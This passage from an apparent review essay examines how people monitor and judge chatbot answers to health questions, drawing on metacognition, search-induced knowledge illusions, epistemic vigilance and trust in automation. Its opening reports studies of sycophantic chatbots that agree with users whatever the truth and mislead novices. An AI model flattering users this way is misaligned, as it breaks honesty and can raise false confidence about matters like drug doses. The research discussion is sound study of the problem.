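If they ask again in different words, get the same reply and treat it as independent evidence, their confidence rises to 96%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with them whatever the cause of the headache, they should still be only 60% sure.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that sycophantic AI can make an ideal Bayesian reasoner more certain of a false hypothesis without bringing them any closer to the truth. The researchers also found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot had effects resembling those of confirming evidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a problem-solving experiment, compared two chatbots that had access to the solutions. One was designed to support users' beliefs even when those beliefs were wrong, and the study reported that this agreement misled novices.

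One reply is that the object level in the original model also responds to the person. Nelson and Narens describe people searching their memory with cues, for example by going through the alphabet to find a first letter. Memory responds to the cue without a model of the person who supplied it, which fits the rule that the object level has no model of the meta level. A chatbot that answers the question it receives does not obviously break this rule either. The rule fails when the chatbot's answer depends on what the user hopes or believes, because the user is then partly monitoring their own opinion.

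Another reply is that the user still decides what to do. The chatbot may influence whether someone takes the tablet, but it is not an equal partner in the decision. This reply is fair for a single factual question, but weaker for a long conversation in which the chatbot asks the questions, suggests what to worry about and offers the next step.

### Keeping the object level inside the user, or moving it out

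In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the user's own thinking as the object level. They define monitoring as assessing one's own thinking and control as directing it, then argue that generative AI demands a great deal of both. They compare the user to a manager delegating work to a team. A manager has to know what they want, divide it into tasks, decide which to delegate and judge the results.

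For someone with a health question, this means knowing what they want to find out and how far they can trust their own judgement of the reply. On this account, the participant in Ramesh's study who could not tell whether a confident answer was right was monitoring well and had good reason to ask a pharmacist.

On this account, the model applies without alteration, and the chatbot's hidden workings and its adaptation to the user become features of a difficult environment instead of exceptions to the theory. But the account explains less about how people find the wrong answer. A person can be aware of their own ignorance and still have no idea which of ten doses to doubt. Tankelevitch and colleagues built their case from existing research and proposed ways of supporting users, such as prompts to plan and evaluate. They did not test whether people who more accurately judge their ability to evaluate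 answers accept fewer wrong ones. To test that, experimenters would have to ask participants to judge each health answer and, separately, to rate their confidence in that judgment.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, move the object level outside the person. In what they call exo-directed monitoring and control, the user's meta level supervises how the AI generates its output. They divide the user's work into three skills. Framing means specifying the task before using the AI, judging (monitoring) means finding faults in the output, and steering (control) means getting the AI to correct them.

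Separating the skills shows where someone went wrong. A patient who notices that a dose looks high but only asks "are you sure?" has judged the answer well but steered the chatbot badly. Apartsin and Aperstein also recognise that outward monitoring places an extra burden on users, who must assess a source whose competence is hidden from them and differs from their own. They therefore propose that people's knowledge of a subject limits how well they can judge answers about it, and that skill in judging will transfer between subjects less easily than skill in framing. The first proposal is very close to the prediction that readers catch errors only where they have knowledge that conflicts with the answer.

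But besides turning monitoring outward, they change how it works. The learner compares the output with an internal model of an adequate solution instead of modelling the process that produced it. A health worker who remembers the vaccine schedule has such a model, but someone who has never heard of labetalol doesn't, and turning their monitoring outward won't give them one.

The evidence is also at an early stage. Apartsin and Aperstein tested their scoring system on simulated learners, using language models to produce the responses and other models to grade them. The three scores responded separately when they varied the simulated skills, so the system can distinguish the skills. No one has yet tested whether the skills are separate in people, or whether judging transfers less well than framing. Apartsin and Aperstein cite a study by McNichols and colleagues (2025) of 16,851 exchanges between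 students and ChatGPT, in which students explicitly verified the output in about 4% of exchanges and corrected it in about 2.5%. Most people may do very little monitoring or control of this kind, which would leave a theory little to describe.

### Mistaking the chatbot's knowledge for one's own

The model's two applications would be hard to separate if people lost track of which knowledge was their own. There is good evidence that this happens with search engines. Fisher, describing nine experiments with Goddu and Keil (2015), reports that searching online led people to count information on the internet as their own knowledge. In the basic design, some people searched online for explanations, such as why golf balls have dimples, and then everyone rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

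Reading the same text without searching for it did not produce the illusion, according to the British Psychological Society's summary. Medical Xpress' *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) reports that the effect persisted even when the search found no answer, but weakened or disappeared when the researchers supplied the link or the questions were about the person's own life. Eliseev and Marsh replicated the main result in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023).

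Speed seems to be part of the reason. *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment by Ward in which people who had taken a knowledge test with Google expected to do better on a later test without it. People whose results arrived 25 seconds late did not expect to do better. This fits Koriat's account of inference from cues, since a fast answer from Google feels somewhat like a fast answer from memory.

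Chatbots are fast too, but they may not have the same effect. A chatbot gives a finished explanation, which is more like receiving a link than searching for one. It also resembles another person. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments in which looking things up through a conversational agent did not raise people's opinion of their own mental abilities, and a humanlike agent may have lowered it. The researchers suggest that talking to an agent clarifies the boundary between one's own knowledge and outside knowledge.

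In Fernandes's studies, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores, but in the second study so did people who worked alone. The studies are nonetheless often taken as evidence of confusion. Aalto University announced the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) relies heavily on the research to argue that AI can improve people's work while making their self-assessment less accurate.

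| Group in the second study | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The first study had no group without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people from earlier research. They estimated that the bias was about twice as large with AI. When they recruited a comparison group and paid for accurate estimates, they found no clear difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), with 704 participants, also found no clear difference. People in all its groups underestimated their results on a six-question final test, by 0.9 questions without AI and by 0.5 to 0.7 with it.

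Another figure from Fernandes's first study is more direct evidence against confusion. Before using ChatGPT, people thought they would solve 11.6 of the problems without it, and afterwards their estimate was the same. If they had mistaken its knowledge for their own, the second estimate should have been higher. Their main error may have been about the chatbot. They thought it could solve nearly 18 problems alone, so it was natural for them to expect to solve about 16 or 17 with its help.

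Some evidence suggests that users can pick up a chatbot's confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it. Picking up the AI's confidence is different from claiming its knowledge as one's own, but it could still stop people from checking.

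If people do sometimes absorb an answer as their own knowledge, their inflated confidence could lead them to rely on AI too little as well as too much. Someone who has learned the wrong dose, for example, might later use it to reject a correct answer. Koch also cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice.

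### Judging a speaker or trusting a machine

People may accept a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. Apartsin and Aperstein draw on two older theories that offer different explanations. The first is epistemic vigilance, which is what Sperber and colleagues (2010) called the ways people protect themselves against being misinformed by others. This includes judging whether the speaker is honest and competent, and whether the claim is coherent and fits what else one believes. The second comes from research on trust in automation, which Lee and See (2004) helped to establish. Researchers in this field study whether people rely on a machine as much as its reliability warrants, and why they become complacent when it usually works.

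All three accounts can explain why someone accepts a dose of 500 mg. They differ about what would make that person doubt it.

| Account | Why the reader accepts the dose | What should make them doubt the same dose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | The answer reads easily and nothing seems wrong | Harder wording, or remembering a lower dose |
| Epistemic vigilance | The source seems honest and competent, and the claim seems plausible | Learning that the source has a motive to mislead, or remembering a lower dose |
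| Trust in automation | The chatbot has usually been right | Having recently seen it make mistakes |

Remembering a lower dose appears twice because epistemic vigilance includes checking a claim against existing beliefs. Evidence that knowledge helps people catch errors therefore supports both accounts equally. The accounts differ most clearly on honesty, which a model of memory leaves out because people don't question whether their own memory is honest. There is no obvious reason for a chatbot's answer about labetalol to be dishonest, so readers' vigilance might be low. It should rise if they learn that the drug's manufacturer sponsors the answers, even if the text stays the same.

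Epistemic vigilance fits some results well but not others. The health workers in Rajasthan were most willing to follow advice attributed to a fellow worker, and laypeople trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. But if doubting the source makes people examine the content more closely, telling them to be sceptical should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and in *Interacting with fallible AI* it mostly did not.

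Trust in automation better explains who checks. In Yazan's experiment, checking was much more strongly related to general trust in chatbots than to the apparent difficulty of the question. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had first seen a run of right ones. But surveys and correlations can't establish that trust came first, and the radiologists weren't compared with a group that began with a less reliable system.

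The accounts also differ about discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A good record should make people more willing to accept all the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, unless they learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. Vigilance could improve discrimination among readers who know something about the subject, by making them use what they know. Under the monitoring model, discrimination depends on whether right and wrong answers contain different cues.

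All three may well work together, with trust and vigilance setting the acceptance threshold and the cues in each answer determining whether it is accepted. But if every influence counts as a change of threshold, no result could count against the model. The model must also predict that, among readers who have seen the same record and believe the same things about the source, an answer that is easier to read should still inspire more confidence and less checking. An experimenter could test this by separately varying the chatbot's record, its apparent motives and the wording, while giving readers the same right and wrong doses. None of these researchers has done so.
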